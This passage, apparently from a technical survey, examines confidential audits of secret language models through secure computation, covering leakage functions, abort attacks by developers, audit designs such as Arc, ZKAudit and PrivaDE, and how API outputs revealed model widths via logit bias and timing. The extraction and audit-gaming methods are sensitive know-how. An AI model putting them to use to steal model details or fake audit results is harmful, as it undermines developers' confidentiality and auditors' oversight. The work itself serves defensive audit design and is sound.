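S_D(1ⁿ, M, r, L_D(M, q, g)) ≈ view_D(M, q, g, n)

and if the parties also end up with the right result. Whatever the auditor's simulator can't reproduce from its inputs, the protocol must not show the auditor.

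In a language-model audit, the parties will probably have to consider at least the following items.

| Item | Who may learn it | Why it is hard to hide | What the parties could do instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Auditor | Most protocols carry out a computation whose structure both sides know | Use a general structure that fits many architectures, at a higher cost |
| Model size | Auditor | Larger models need more messages and more time | Round the size up to an agreed class |
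| Number of prompts | Developer | The work grows with every prompt | Fix the number publicly, or add dummy prompts |
| Answer lengths | Either | The model writes one token at a time, so long answers take more steps | Run every answer to the maximum length |
| Running time | Both | Anyone can read a clock | Release everything at a fixed time |

Hiding an item takes extra resources. If answers average 200 tokens and the limit is 2,000, hiding their length by running every answer to the limit means generating ten times as many tokens. The parties may reasonably put the item in the leakage function instead. Some disclosures also happen before the run. Under the procedure of Trask and colleagues, each side can upload a mock version of its model or benchmark so that the other can write compatible code. Whatever the mock version reveals about the real model or benchmark belongs on the list.

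The parties also need to check what each permitted leak could reveal if one of them cheats. The developer writes the inference code, so it could make the code pause before each answer for a length of time that encodes the words of the prompt. If the developer is allowed to see how long each answer takes, it can then decode the prompts from those times. The protocol would still satisfy the definition, because the trusted party gives the developer the same running times. So when the parties choose L_D, they have to consider the most revealing code the developer could submit, not only the code it would normally use.

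### What the list adds to "only the score"

Suppose the auditor works out from the size of the messages that the model has 80 layers. Under the clause "the auditor learns only the score", the two sides could argue about whether this is a breach. The auditor might say that any computation reveals its rough size, and the developer might reply that the number of layers isn't a score.

With the ideal functionality, whether the protocol may reveal the number of layers depends on the list L_A. If L_A includes the architecture, the developer has agreed to disclose it. If nothing on the list reveals the number of layers, the protocol fails its security definition, because the simulator would have to produce messages of the right size without knowing that number. This is true whether or not anyone considers the information valuable. The developer can then decide whether to demand a better protocol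 or add the number of layers to the list.

The same test protects the auditor from unreasonable complaints. If the model fails on prompts about chemical weapons, the auditor may conclude that the model's safeguards in that area are weak. This isn't a breach, because the conclusion follows from the auditor's own prompts and the result. The developer has to consider separately how much each listed item gives away before it agrees to the list.

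Anything unlisted counts as a breach, but a proof rules out only breaches that would appear in a party's view. The previous section defined the view to include the messages a party receives but not when they arrive, so a proof that uses this definition can't exclude a leak through timing. If the parties care about timing or a machine's memory or electricity use, they have to include these in the view.

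### Why the order of delivery matters

Steps 7 and 8 give the auditor the result before the developer gets it. If the order were reversed, a developer whose model failed could stop the run and report a hardware fault. The auditor would have no result and no way to show that there had been one. *Secure Multiparty Computation With Identifiable Abort From Vindicating Release* calls general-purpose protocols "fundamentally vulnerable" to this kind of attack when half or more of the parties may cheat, which includes every audit between two parties.

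An apparent fault also gives the developer a reason to ask for another run. Suppose 2.5% of the model's answers to prompts of this kind are unsafe, so it ought to fail. On 1,000 independent prompts, it would give 25 unsafe answers on average, but about 18% of the time it would give 20 or fewer and pass. A developer who can abort every failing run and repeat the test with fresh prompts has about a 55% chance of passing within four runs. Unless somebody records the aborted runs, the public will see only the pass.

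### Delivering to the auditor first

The simplest remedy is to give the auditor the result first, as the program above does. This doesn't conflict with the impossibility of complete fairness, because the auditor can still withhold the result from the developer. In a protocol, this amounts to computing a signed result for the auditor alone. The auditor then passes it to the developer, who can check the signature.

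An auditor who withholds a result can harm the developer, which may lose a certificate it has earned or learn of a failure from the newspapers. But an auditor's job is to report, and a contract can set a deadline for telling the developer. A missed deadline is easy to prove, unlike a faked hardware fault.

The auditor-first order also depends on the leakage function. In step 5 the developer receives the value of L_D, and it can still abort before step 7. Suppose L_D includes the length of each answer. Refusals are usually shorter than instructions for making something dangerous, so the developer can estimate the number of unsafe answers and abort if there seem to be too many. Moving step 5 to the end of the program would not solve this if the developer's computers can observe the lengths during a real run, because the developer's simulator would then need them at that stage too. The parties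 would have to hide the lengths from the developer, for example by running every answer to the maximum length.

Under the procedure of Trask and colleagues, either the developer or the auditor can start the enclave, and they choose whether one or both of them will receive the result. The party that starts the enclave can also switch it off, but otherwise has no more privileges than the other party. If the developer is the host and only the auditor receives the result, the developer can still switch off the enclave, but must decide whether to do so without seeing the score.

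Lindell and Rabin (2017), in *Secure Two-Party Computation with Fairness*, point out that many two-party functions can be computed fairly. Two parties computing such a function would not have to choose an order. But they would need a proof for their particular function, which most audits probably won't have.

### Making an abort count

A second remedy allows parties to abort but attaches consequences to doing so. *Secure Multi-Party Computation with Identifiable Abort* (Ishai, Ostrovsky and Zikas, 2015) studied protocols in which an abort reveals the identity of at least one cheating party. This helps most when a cheater could hide among many parties. In a two-party audit, the honest party already knows that the other one stopped but has difficulty convincing a regulator, because a developer that aborts can claim that the auditor's computer failed.

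The audit therefore needs evidence that outsiders can check. Baum, Orsini and colleagues combine identifiable abort with such evidence in *Efficient constant-round mpc with identifiable abort and public verifiability*. Producing this evidence can expose confidential data. The method in *Secure Multiparty Computation With Identifiable Abort From Vindicating Release* relies on "selective revealing of committed input values", and in an audit those inputs are the weights and the prompts. Before using such a method, the parties would have to establish which values a dispute could expose and write the program so that the trusted party hands them over after an abort.

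Cryptographic evidence can show who stopped sending valid messages, but not why, so a real power cut looks the same as a faked one. It seems fairer to publish every abort alongside the final result than to count each one as a failure, which would be harsh on a developer with unreliable hardware. Readers who see that a developer aborted three runs before passing can judge for themselves, and a single genuine fault does little harm to an honest developer.

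Another possible consequence is a financial penalty. *PrivaDE* (Wong, Ciampi et al., 2025) proposes that both parties pay deposits into a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. Whoever has to send the last message must submit it to the contract, in encrypted form or by reference, before a deadline. A party that misses the deadline loses its deposit, and the other party receives compensation. *PrivaDE* is designed for the sale of training data, where the sums may be modest. For an audit, the deposit would have to exceed what a failing result would cost the developer, which could be very large if the result decides whether a model may be released.

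### Arc: registered models and permitted audits

Two designs from 2024, Arc and ZKAudit, are early attempts to state precisely what an audit of a secret model reveals. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand et al., 2024) defines Arc's rules as an ideal functionality. Arc is for several organisations, such as banks, that train a model together on data they don't want to show one another. A client who receives a prediction from the model can later ask for an audit of it, for example to find out which features of a loan application led to a refusal.

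The functionality covers training, prediction and auditing. The trusted party keeps a list of models with their training datasets, and a list of the models' predictions. When a client requests an audit, the trusted party checks that the audit function belongs to a permitted set, that the model is on the list, and that this model made the prediction. If any check fails, the trusted party reports the client as malicious to the computers running the audit, and halts. Otherwise, it applies the function to the prediction, the model and the training data, and sends the output only to the client.

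The permitted functions can differ widely in what they disclose. One of Arc's functions traces a prediction back to individual training examples. Another gives only the relative influence of each organisation's whole dataset. Lycklama and colleagues recommend this as a way to hold someone accountable while revealing less. A third returns a single bit indicating whether the prediction would stay the same under small random changes to the input.

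Arc's functionality also includes the information that leaks to an attacker. The attacker learns an identifier for every model the parties train, and which audit function an honest client has requested. If the parties train on unencrypted data, an attacker who controls one of the training computers also gets the data and the model. This last leak is very large, but an organisation can learn about it by reading the functionality.

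Arc uses both of the remedies above for aborts. The model's owner can disrupt an audit, but only the client gets the output, so an owner who isn't colluding with the client has to decide whether to disrupt the audit without seeing the output. The functionality also makes the attacker name at least one cheating party, though only the computers that run the audit learn the name. Lycklama and colleagues considered telling everyone, but judged that protocols for this were too inefficient.

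Their proof shows that Arc's protocol matches this functionality even if the attacker's parties break the rules, provided the attacker chooses which parties to corrupt in advance. At least one party that provides an input or receives an output must also be honest, as must at least one of the computers in every phase that uses secure computation. The proof treats the underlying secure computation as an ideal component, so it also depends on the security of the software that implements that component. It doesn't cover the choice of audit functions. Lycklama and colleagues leave that to the people who set up the system, and warn them in a footnote to take special care over what the outputs reveal.

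### ZKAudit: a proof from the developer

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) introduces ZKAudit, which instead uses zero-knowledge proofs. The developer first publishes commitments to its training data and weights, with a proof that training on this data produced these weights. An outsider then sends an audit function, such as a check for copyrighted works in the training data. The developer computes the function and publishes the output with a proof that it is correct.

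Waiwitlikhit and colleagues claim two properties. Knowledge soundness means, roughly, that the developer can't cheat in the training or in computing the audit function. Zero knowledge means that the outsider learns nothing about the data and weights except the output. The outsider also learns the architecture, because the proofs concern a training procedure for a model whose structure is public. The paper lists this as a limitation, and in the program above, the architecture belongs in L_A.

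Unlike that program, ZKAudit protects only one side. The developer sees the audit function, so an auditor can't use it to run secret prompts. The developer also sees the output first and is the one who publishes it. The proof prevents a false result, but a developer who dislikes the true result can withhold it. ZKAudit needs an outside rule, such as a legal deadline, to make withholding the result count against the developer.

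*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nine schemes that use cryptography to certify secret models. Most of them either did not specify when the developer sees the test data or assumed that the developer's model or training data was honest. A developer that sees the test data before committing to a model can prepare one for those questions, and every proof will still be correct. The paper therefore defines security so that passing must indicate how the model performs on fresh data of the same kind. In its protocol, the developer must commit to its model before the auditor draws the test data and sends it over. The order of steps 1 and 2 matters less in the program above, because the developer never sees the prompts, but it becomes crucial if a design reveals the prompts or the auditor reuses them.

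In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026), the developer and the auditor agree on a large set of possible questions, but the developer doesn't see which ones the auditor selects. The auditor fetches the model's outputs for its selection by private information retrieval, a technique for reading entries in a database without showing the database's owner which ones. The auditor then calculates the score itself. To pass reliably, the developer has to make its model behave well across the whole set. Written as an ideal functionality, this design would leak the large set to the developer and give the auditor the answers to its selected questions instead of one word.

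### PrivaDE: a proof that includes its leaks

PrivaDE, a 2025 design by Wong and colleagues, is closer to the audit with two secrets. One party owns a model, and the other owns a dataset it hopes to sell. They want to score how useful the data would be to the model before either shows the other what it owns. The model's owner corresponds to the developer, and the data's owner corresponds to an auditor with secret prompts.

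Running the entire model under secure computation would be slow, so PrivaDE splits the model into three blocks of layers. The parties compute the first block jointly, and the data owner gets its output. The model owner sends the weights of the middle block to the data owner, who runs it locally and returns the output. The model owner then runs the last block privately, and the parties compute the score together.

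Wong and colleagues define PrivaDE's ideal functionality as a trusted party that gives the data owner the weights of the model's middle block, gives the model owner that block's output for each evaluated data point, and gives both the score. Revealing the middle block's weights is therefore not a breach of secrecy under this definition. The model's architecture is public from the start. Their theorem states that PrivaDE matches this trusted party even against a malicious participant, so a cheating data owner can learn nothing about the first and last blocks beyond what it could work out from the items it would receive anyway.

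The theorem applies to a version of PrivaDE with complete zero-knowledge proofs that each party ran its blocks correctly. In their timing tests, Wong and colleagues replaced these proofs with spot checks, which are much faster. In one of their examples, with 100 data points and ten layers, the spot checks have a just over 80% chance of catching a party that falsifies ten of the points. A cheater who succeeds almost one time in five has far more than a negligible advantage, so the reported speeds are for a weaker protocol than the one the theorem covers. The largest model they tested had about 4.5 million parameters, and they first replaced it with a smaller imitation of about 1.7 million.

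The theorem takes the listed leaks as given, so Wong and colleagues use other methods to judge whether those leaks are acceptable. For the model owner, they propose experiments that measure how well a data owner could rebuild the missing first block from a limited number of queries, and how useful the exposed layers would be for other tasks. For the data owner, they train a second model to reconstruct the original images from the middle block's output. They accept a division of the model if the reconstructions' average similarity to the originals is below 0.3, where identical images score 1. These tests measure only how well particular attacks work, and a better attack could recover more from the same output without contradicting the theorem.

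## What a permitted result reveals about the model

An audit's result always reveals something about the model, even if the protocol reveals nothing else. Output leakage is what someone can infer about a secret input from the permitted result.

The simulation-based definition does not limit what the result reveals, because the simulator receives the result. An audit can therefore meet the definition and still reveal the model, like the protocol that reveals one party's whole input. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, write that if a function is "inherently disclosive", the privacy that secure computation offers is "meaningless".

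No developer would agree to an audit that outputs its weights. But results that look much more modest can have the same defect.

### A test with one prompt

Suppose the auditor submits a single yes-or-no question and the scoring function marks "yes" as unsafe. The score then reveals the model's answer. If the developer trained the model on internal documents and the question concerns an unreleased product, a promise that the auditor will see only the score does not keep that answer confidential, even if the protocol is secure.

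Requiring a minimum number of prompts doesn't fix this, because even a total over 1,000 answers can reveal a single one. The auditor chooses the prompts and perhaps the scoring function too. In the example audit, a model passes with up to 20 unsafe answers. A dishonest auditor could submit a scoring function that always marks 20 particular prompts unsafe, always marks 979 others safe, and judges only the answer to the remaining prompt. The total is then either 20 or 21, so the audit's verdict reveals whether that one answer was scored as unsafe.

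If the auditor receives the number of unsafe answers, it can do this even with a scoring function that the developer has approved. It picks nine prompts and submits one copy of the first, two of the second, four of the third, doubling up to 256 copies of the ninth. It fills the other 489 places with prompts that any model would answer safely. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, each combination of nine verdicts produces a different total, so the auditor can work out all nine verdicts from the total. The trusted party could reject duplicates, but the auditor could then submit paraphrases. To rule this out, an independent reviewer would have to check the prompts in confidence, as well as the scoring function.

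### Counting the bits

The number of values a result can take limits how much it can reveal. If there are N possible values, seeing the result multiplies anyone's chance of guessing a secret by at most N. This is because someone who hasn't seen the result could pick one of the N values at random and guess as if it were the real result, and that pick would be right one time in N. In bits, the limit is the base-2 logarithm of N.

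Suppose each answer in the 1,000-prompt audit is 500 tokens long and the model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000. Each token then carries at most 16.6 bits.

| What the auditor receives | Possible values | Limit in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 2 | 1 |
| Number of unsafe answers | 1,001 | about 10 |
| A verdict on each prompt | 2 to the power of 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Every answer in full | 100,000 to the power of 500,000 | about 8.3 million |

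A model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each contains 1.6 trillion bits. The developer would have to hand over the full answers from almost 200,000 such audits to disclose that many bits.

The auditor usually learns less than the limits allow. An auditor who is already 90% sure that the model will pass learns a little under half a bit from the verdict, on average. Anyone with another language model can also predict much of an ordinary English answer.

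These limits hold regardless of the auditor's skill or computing power. They rule out the worst outcome, in which an auditor with no other source of information reconstructs a large model's weights from one ordinary audit. They offer less protection against imitation, because a competitor with a good model of its own may gain something from a thousand well-chosen answers without needing an exact copy of the weights.

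### Why the number of bits doesn't measure the harm

Some of the secrets that developers guard can be stated in a few bits. One is the model's width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token as it passes through the layers. A width of up to 16,384 fits in 14 bits. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, note that the widths of deployed models are almost always multiples of powers of two. If the width is a multiple of 128, there are only 128 possibilities, and seven bits are enough. Whether the developer trained on a particular novel is a single bit, and revealing it could cost the developer a lot of money in a copyright case.

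Conversely, many of a model's bits are worth little. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies typically store large production models with only 4 or 8 bits per weight, so a thief could do without at least half of the 1.6 trillion bits.

A developer deciding whether a result is safe to release has to ask which secrets the result depends on and how easily someone could infer them from it. Comparing the result's size with the model's size can't answer those questions. Researchers have publicly worked out the answers for the model's width.

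### How output scores exposed a model's width

Before a language model chooses a token, it calculates a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. An auditor may well want these numbers, because they show how close the model came to giving a different answer. If the example audit returned all 100,000 scores for each of the 500,000 tokens, at 16 bits per score, the auditor would receive 800 billion bits, half as many as the weights contain.

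The scores contain much less information than that, because they aren't independent of one another. The model's last layer calculates them as

z = Wx

where x is a list of h numbers, h is the width, z is the list of scores, and W is a fixed table of weights with one row for each token in the vocabulary. However long z is, only h numbers can vary from one prompt to the next.

If the width were 2, every list of scores would be a mixture of the same two lists, the columns of W, in different proportions. Someone who had collected two lists that weren't multiples of each other could produce every later one by mixing them. With a width of h, this takes h lists, none of them a mixture of the others. Standard linear algebra can find that number, and therefore the width, even when rounding makes the scores slightly inexact. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025)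 calls this constraint the softmax bottleneck and finds a similar regularity in scores over whole sequences of tokens.

Carlini and colleagues first tried the method on open models, where they could check the answer. For Pythia 1.4B, which has a width of 2,048, the count of independent lists stopped growing at 2,048. For the small version of GPT-2, which has a width of 768, the method gave 757 because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions. An auditor who received all the scores in the example audit would have 500,000 lists, far more than needed to find a width of 16,384.

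No commercial provider that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned full lists of scores. Some APIs returned log-probabilities for the few most likely tokens and let users raise or lower the scores of tokens they named, a feature called logit bias. The researchers reconstructed the full lists by using both features together in many slightly different queries, although each feature looks harmless alone and had good uses for programmers.

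With OpenAI's permission, researchers tested five of its models and found the width of each, which OpenAI confirmed. The older models ada, babbage and babbage-002 had widths of 1,024, 2,048 and 1,536, which had not previously been confirmed. Finding each one cost one or two dollars. Finding the widths of the two versions of GPT-3.5 cost $200 and $800, and OpenAI asked the researchers not to publish those two widths.

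They also recovered the last layer's weight matrix W, multiplied by an unknown h-by-h matrix, for ada ($4) and babbage ($12). The scores alone can't determine the unknown matrix. They didn't attempt this on GPT-3.5, to keep its weights secure, but estimated that it would cost $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for the other.

Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning this one layer and no obvious way to extend the method to earlier layers. The model's width is more useful to learn, since it often indicates roughly how large the whole model is.

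Carlini and colleagues assume that the API is a perfect oracle, which returns its answer and leaks nothing else, through timing or any other route. This assumption is the most important part of the paper for confidential audits, because a trusted party behaves the same way. If OpenAI had run its models inside a flawless secure computation with the same inputs and outputs, the researchers would have learned just as much.

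### Closing the gap, partly

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the method fail or cost more. Carlini and colleagues discuss several possible defences, all of which take something away from users or add work for the provider. Providers could remove logit bias, add noise to the scores, or limit the number of biased queries for each prompt. If the provider sets that limit just below the model's width, anyone who discovers the limit also learns the approximate width. A provider could also make the model look wider than it is by adding random numbers to the last layer's input, as the researchers did to make GPT-2 appear to have a width of 1,024.

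Ellis and colleagues report that by 2026 most commercial APIs returned the log-probability of only the chosen token and no longer offered logit bias. They showed that the model's width can still be estimated, though less precisely. Their method chooses prompts that lead the model to produce many different tokens and collects the log-probabilities of tokens that appear under all of these prompts. On 32 open models, its estimates were off by 23% on average. Four were exact, and twelve were within 10%.

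The method needs more than 200 billion tokens for models with billions of parameters. At an assumed $1 per million tokens, that would cost more than $200,000. The example audit would have to run 400,000 times to produce as much text. The API changes clearly helped, since they made a cheap, exact measurement expensive and approximate.

Ellis and colleagues also timed how long each model took to produce its first token. Combining these times with the estimated width gave the numbers of layers and parameters to within about 53% on average, for models with at least three billion parameters. This part used only ten million tokens and exploited a timing leak, not the output itself.

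Ellis and colleagues describe a method by Li (2026) that estimates a model's size from its answers to obscure factual questions, without needing scores or timing. The model can answer these questions only from memory, and larger models can memorise more, so the share of correct answers indicates the model's size once someone has calibrated the test on open models of known size. If an auditor filled its 1,000 places with such questions, the number of correct answers would give a rough estimate of the number of parameters. That result is limited to ten bits and looks like any other benchmark score.

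Removing the scores is not enough if users can still set logit bias. Carlini and colleagues had already found that users who can bias tokens can work out the differences between scores from the model's chosen tokens alone. In exact arithmetic, users could learn only these differences, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the model's choice. But computers round their numbers, and *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) shows that the rounding reveals the constant too, a leak that an analysis treating the scores as exact numbers would have missed. The paper's method worked on all 128 inputs tested with each of three widely used programs for running models.

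Scores can also reveal parts of the model's input. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) found that when a model answers questions about an image, its few highest scores can leak image details unrelated to the question. In some cases they leak as many details as a direct projection of the model's internal state. In an audit, this could be a problem if the input includes hidden instructions from the developer. Activations and gradients, which some auditors ask for, come from still further inside the model.

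These results suggest that the parties to an audit should describe its output in much more detail than "black-box access". They need to specify how many scores the auditor gets for each token, how precise the scores are, and which settings the auditor may change. They also have to consider outputs and settings in combination, since log-probabilities and logit bias together revealed far more than a reader of the API's manual would have guessed.

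### What the auditor already knows

Most auditors already have some information about a model, and a permitted result can reveal more when combined with it. Suppose an auditor receives a verdict on each of 1,000 prompts, and 17 of the answers are unsafe. It then runs the same prompts on a model with public weights and gets unsafe answers to exactly the same 17. If the two models failed independently, they would have about 0.3 failures in common on average. Models tend to fail on the same difficult prompts, so some overlap is expected, but a perfect match would strongly suggest that the developer built its proprietary model from the public one. An auditor without the public model's verdicts could not infer this from the first set of verdicts alone.

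In 1977, Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not enable anyone to learn something about a person that they couldn't have learned without it. Dwork and Naor proved that no useful release can meet this goal against all auxiliary information that a recipient might have.

In their example, a person's exact height is sensitive, and a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. Someone knows that Terry Gross, an American radio host, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. Neither this fact nor the average reveals much by itself, but together they give her exact height, whether or not her own data are in the database.

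Even a one-bit audit result can reveal a fact about the training data when the auditor has outside information. Suppose a former employee knows how the model will perform and whether the developer trained it on a certain novel. The employee tells the auditor that the model will pass if the developer used the novel and fail if it didn't. If the auditor previously thought a pass and a fail equally likely, whether or not the developer used the novel, the auditor learns nothing about the training data from the remark alone. After seeing the result, the auditor can tell whether the developer used the novel.

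Dwork and Naor's proof generalises this trick. Let w be the useful information that people get from the release and can't predict beforehand, and let y be a secret. Someone who knows the data extracts from w a random-looking string r, as long as y, and gives the adversary the exclusive-or of y and r. Because r masks y, the exclusive-or is practically useless until the release lets the adversary calculate r and recover y. In the simplest version of the proof, w must have more than three times as many unpredictable bits as y, so a more informative release can expose longer secrets. Another version covers releases that are only approximately right, so adding some noise to the result doesn't prevent the attack.

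Dwork and Naor's theorem shows that nobody can certify a useful result as harmless without assuming something about what its readers know. It applies only to useful results, since a blank report would be perfectly safe. In their words, "the obstacle is usefulness itself". They admit that their adversary is "arguably contrived", and real employees don't leak secrets in the form of riddles. The theorem doesn't show that every release does harm, and they warn against giving up on privacy because of it.

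Encryption can achieve semantic security, but a database can't achieve Dalenius's similar goal, because encryption treats the intended recipient and the eavesdropper differently. Only the recipient has the key, so a message can inform the recipient without being useful to the eavesdropper. A database has only one audience, the analyst, who, like an auditor, is meant to learn something and is also the person to guard against.

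The theorem doesn't contradict the security definition for joint computation either. The simulator in Dwork and Naor's theorem gets the auxiliary information but not the result, while the simulator in the security definition gets both, so any harm from combining them also occurs in the ideal world and doesn't count against the protocol. A security proof therefore shows the developer that the protocol is no worse than a trusted party. The developer may care more about whether the audit will leave it worse off than refusing would have, and no proof can rule that out for every auditor, whatever the auditor knows. Dwork and Naor propose differential privacy, a weaker guarantee that limits how much any one person's data can change the likelihood of each result.

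### Searchable encryption: an exact leak, badly judged

A stated leak poses the same problem as a permitted result, since the simulator receives it too. Cryptographers have about two decades of experience with this problem from searchable encryption, in which a client stores encrypted documents on a server and searches them for a word without showing the server the word or the documents. A technique called oblivious RAM can hide even which documents the server returns, but it is slow, so most practical schemes let the server see some of what happens.

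Curtmola, Garay and colleagues (2006), in *Searchable Symmetric Encryption*, showed how to state this precisely. They noticed that researchers usually described their schemes as leaking only the list of documents that match each search. Every earlier scheme except oblivious RAM also leaked the search pattern, which shows whether two searches were for the same word. Curtmola and colleagues defined a "trace" containing exactly what the client is willing to leak, required a simulator to reproduce the server's view from the trace alone, and proved that their schemes met this standard. Chase and Kamara (2011), in *Structured Encryption and Controlled Disclosure*, the full version of a 2010 conference paper, extended the approach to other kinds of data, such as graphs.

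These definitions were careful and the proofs were sound, but they did not address what a server could infer from a list of matching documents. *Access Pattern disclosure on Searchable Encryption* (Islam, Kuzu and Kantarcioglu, 2012) was the first systematic study of that question. In one of its examples, a server holds a collection of documents about baseball and sees three encrypted search words that often match the same documents. If the server knows what the collection is about, it can guess that the words are "New", "York" and "Yankees". Some documents mention the city or the state but not the team, so the two words that appear together most often must be "New" and "York", and the third must be "Yankees".

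A program based on this idea identified about 80% of the search words when tested on a collection of real emails. It needed some background knowledge, mainly an estimate of how often pairs of words appear in the same document. It would work against any scheme that reveals which documents match, and it did not break the encryption.

Later work showed that this result overstated the risk in one way and understated it in another. *Revisiting Leakage Abuse Attacks* (Blackstone, Kamara and Moataz, 2020) points out that the background knowledge in the 2012 experiment came from data that were not independent of the emails under attack. When Cash and others repeated the experiment with independent data, the program identified no search words. It worked reasonably well only if the server already knew at least 95% of the documents, in which case the server would have little need for an attack.

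But Blackstone and colleagues also found better attacks. Two of them recovered at least a fifth of the searches when the server knew as little as 5% of the documents, if the client searched for words that match relatively many documents. For rarer words, the same two attacks needed to know at least half of the documents, or failed altogether. Some of the new attacks used only the sizes of the matching documents and worked even against searches based on oblivious RAM, which many researchers had recommended as the safe alternative. *Hiding the Access Pattern is Not Enough* (2020) makes a similar point about the search pattern, which can reveal searches even if a scheme hides which documents match.

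The same thing is now happening with the databases that language models use to look up information. These databases return the records closest in meaning to a query, rather than those that match its exact words. Some encrypted versions let the server see which records it returns, though not their contents. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *More Than You Expect!*, found that records returned together tend to belong to the same category, so the server can sort them into groups. If it also knows the categories of 1% of the records, it can label the rest, with 28% to 84% accuracy on the four datasets tested. In a hospital's database, the categories might be diagnoses.

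In all of these cases, the designers stated the leak exactly but misjudged what it would reveal. *Practical Passive Leakage-Abuse Attacks Against Symmetric Searchable Encryption* (Giraud, Anzala-Yamajako and colleagues, 2017) observes that a scheme can be provably secure for an explicit leak while it remains difficult to determine how much someone could infer from that leak in practice. The parties to an audit could easily make the same mistake. A lawyer could read the exact statement "The auditor learns which of its prompts the model failed" without realizing that the auditor may be able to identify the public model from which the developer started.

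### What stating the leak is good for

The definitions still gave researchers much more to test than a vague promise that "the server learns nothing important" would have. Because the designers of searchable encryption had written down what leaked, other people could study the leak without taking any particular scheme apart, and their findings applied to every scheme with the same leak. They could also propose fixes. Islam and colleagues suggested adding false matches as noise. Blackstone and colleagues designed a scheme that hides how often two searches match the same documents, and recommended padding and newer schemes that hide document sizes. They also identified settings in which every attack they knew of failed, so clients could keep using existing schemes there.

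This process was slow and is still incomplete. Six years passed between the definition by Curtmola and colleagues and the first systematic study of the leak it permitted. Kornaropoulos, Moyer and colleagues (2022) describe a "cat-and-mouse game" in which researchers assume that a slightly altered leak is safe until someone publishes an attack designed for it. They propose a general way to measure how much privacy remains after a stated leak, without relying on which attacks exist.

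Delay does more harm to a developer than to the owner of an encrypted database, who can at least move to a better scheme before the next search. A developer can't recall an audit result, so it makes sense to study the output before the first audit by running the same function on open models and asking skilled people to infer what they can, much as Ellis and colleagues did with their 32 models. Such a trial can find only the attacks that somebody thinks of. The limit in bits covers all attacks, including future ones, but it is useful only when the result is short. A developer that releases one word knows that it has given away at most one bit, though it should still check what that bit reveals. For a developer that releases a thousand full answers, a limit of 8.3 million bits gives little assurance, and it has to rely mainly on the trial.

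## Repeated audits and limits on total disclosure

A developer that agrees to one confidential audit will probably face more, because it releases new versions of the model, the auditor writes new prompts, and other auditors want to run their own tests. Repeated audits raise two separate problems, which cryptographers discuss under the term "composition". Protocols that are secure alone may stop being secure when they run together. Even if they all stay secure, their permitted results may together reveal more than the developer would have agreed to disclose at once.

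### One protocol at a time

An audit usually combines several smaller protocols. One might commit the developer to its weights, another might let the two parties compute the verdict jointly, and a third might sign the verdict. The modular composition theorem that Canetti proved in 2000 lets designers analyse such a system in pieces. They first write the audit as if a trusted party carried out each smaller task, and prove that this version is secure. They then replace each call to the trusted party with a real protocol that is secure for that task. The theorem guarantees that the resulting system is also secure.

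In symbols, let π be the overall protocol, let f₁, …, fₘ be the tasks that it leaves to the trusted party, and let ρ₁, …, ρₘ be real protocols that securely compute them. For every attacker A on the finished system, there is an attacker A′ on the version with the trusted party such that

EXEC(π with f₁, …, fₘ; A′) ≈ EXEC(π with ρ₁, …, ρₘ; A)

where each side is the joint output of all the parties and the attacker. If π with the trusted party securely computes some function g, then π with the real protocols does so as well.

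Canetti concentrated on groups with an honest majority. Lindell states the corresponding theorem for two parties, one of them malicious, as in an audit. A series of audits is a simple special case in which π only calls the same task repeatedly.

The proof divides the attacker into segments. The segment that attacks ρ₁ starts with everything the attacker has learned so far, which counts as auxiliary information. Because ρ₁ is secure for all auxiliary information, the proof can replace that segment with a simulator.

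This works only if every party finishes one of the smaller protocols before anyone starts the next. In one of Canetti's examples, Bob's number should first go to Carol, and then Alice's number should go to Bob. Suppose the protocol for each step is secure on its own, but the first takes several rounds and Alice's part in it ends after one. If she sends Bob her number immediately, the combination is insecure, because a dishonest Bob can still change what Carol receives and make it depend on Alice's number.

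### Audits that overlap in time

Two auditors who test a model in the same week may well break the condition. Canetti's *Security and Composition of Cryptographic Protocols* describes a zero-knowledge protocol that is safe in one run but reveals the whole secret in two simultaneous runs. It uses puzzles that the prover can solve, but the verifier can't solve them or even tell a correct solution from a random string.

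The protocol begins with an ordinary zero-knowledge proof and adds an odd exchange at the end. The prover sends a puzzle, and the verifier replies with an attempted solution and a puzzle of its own. If the attempt is correct, the prover reveals its secret. Otherwise, the prover solves the verifier's puzzle. This is harmless in a single run, because the verifier can't solve the prover's puzzle and learns nothing from the prover's solution, which looks random to it. But a verifier with two open runs can take the puzzle it received in the second run and submit it as its own in the first. The prover solves it, the verifier returns the solution in the second run, and the prover reveals the secret.

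Nobody would design an audit this way, but the protocol meets the ordinary definition, so that definition can't be enough for simultaneous runs. Testing a few simultaneous runs isn't enough either. Canetti notes that in most settings, for any number i, one can construct a protocol that is safe for i simultaneous runs but not for i + 1.

Canetti (2001), in *Universally Composable Security*, strengthened the definition by giving the judge more to do. In the ordinary definition, the judge in effect supplies the inputs at the start and examines the outputs at the end. In the stronger one, an "environment" takes the judge's place. It stands for everything outside the protocol, including other protocols and their attackers, and it can exchange messages with the attacker at any moment during the run. A protocol π is universally composable for a trusted party F if for every efficient attacker A there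 is an efficient simulator S such that, for every efficient environment E,

EXEC(F, S, E) ≈ EXEC(π, A, E)

where each side is the environment's verdict on which world it is in. The verifier with two open runs shows why the extra messages matter, since it carried a puzzle out of one run and brought the solution back while both were still going on. A protocol that meets the stronger definition stays secure alongside any number of others, including ones that its designers have never heard of.

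### Why many tasks then need a trusted set-up

The stronger definition rules out a common proof technique. Many security proofs, including the one for the square-root protocol, rely on a simulator that restarts the attacker when a guess is wrong. A simulator can't restart the environment, which is outside its control.

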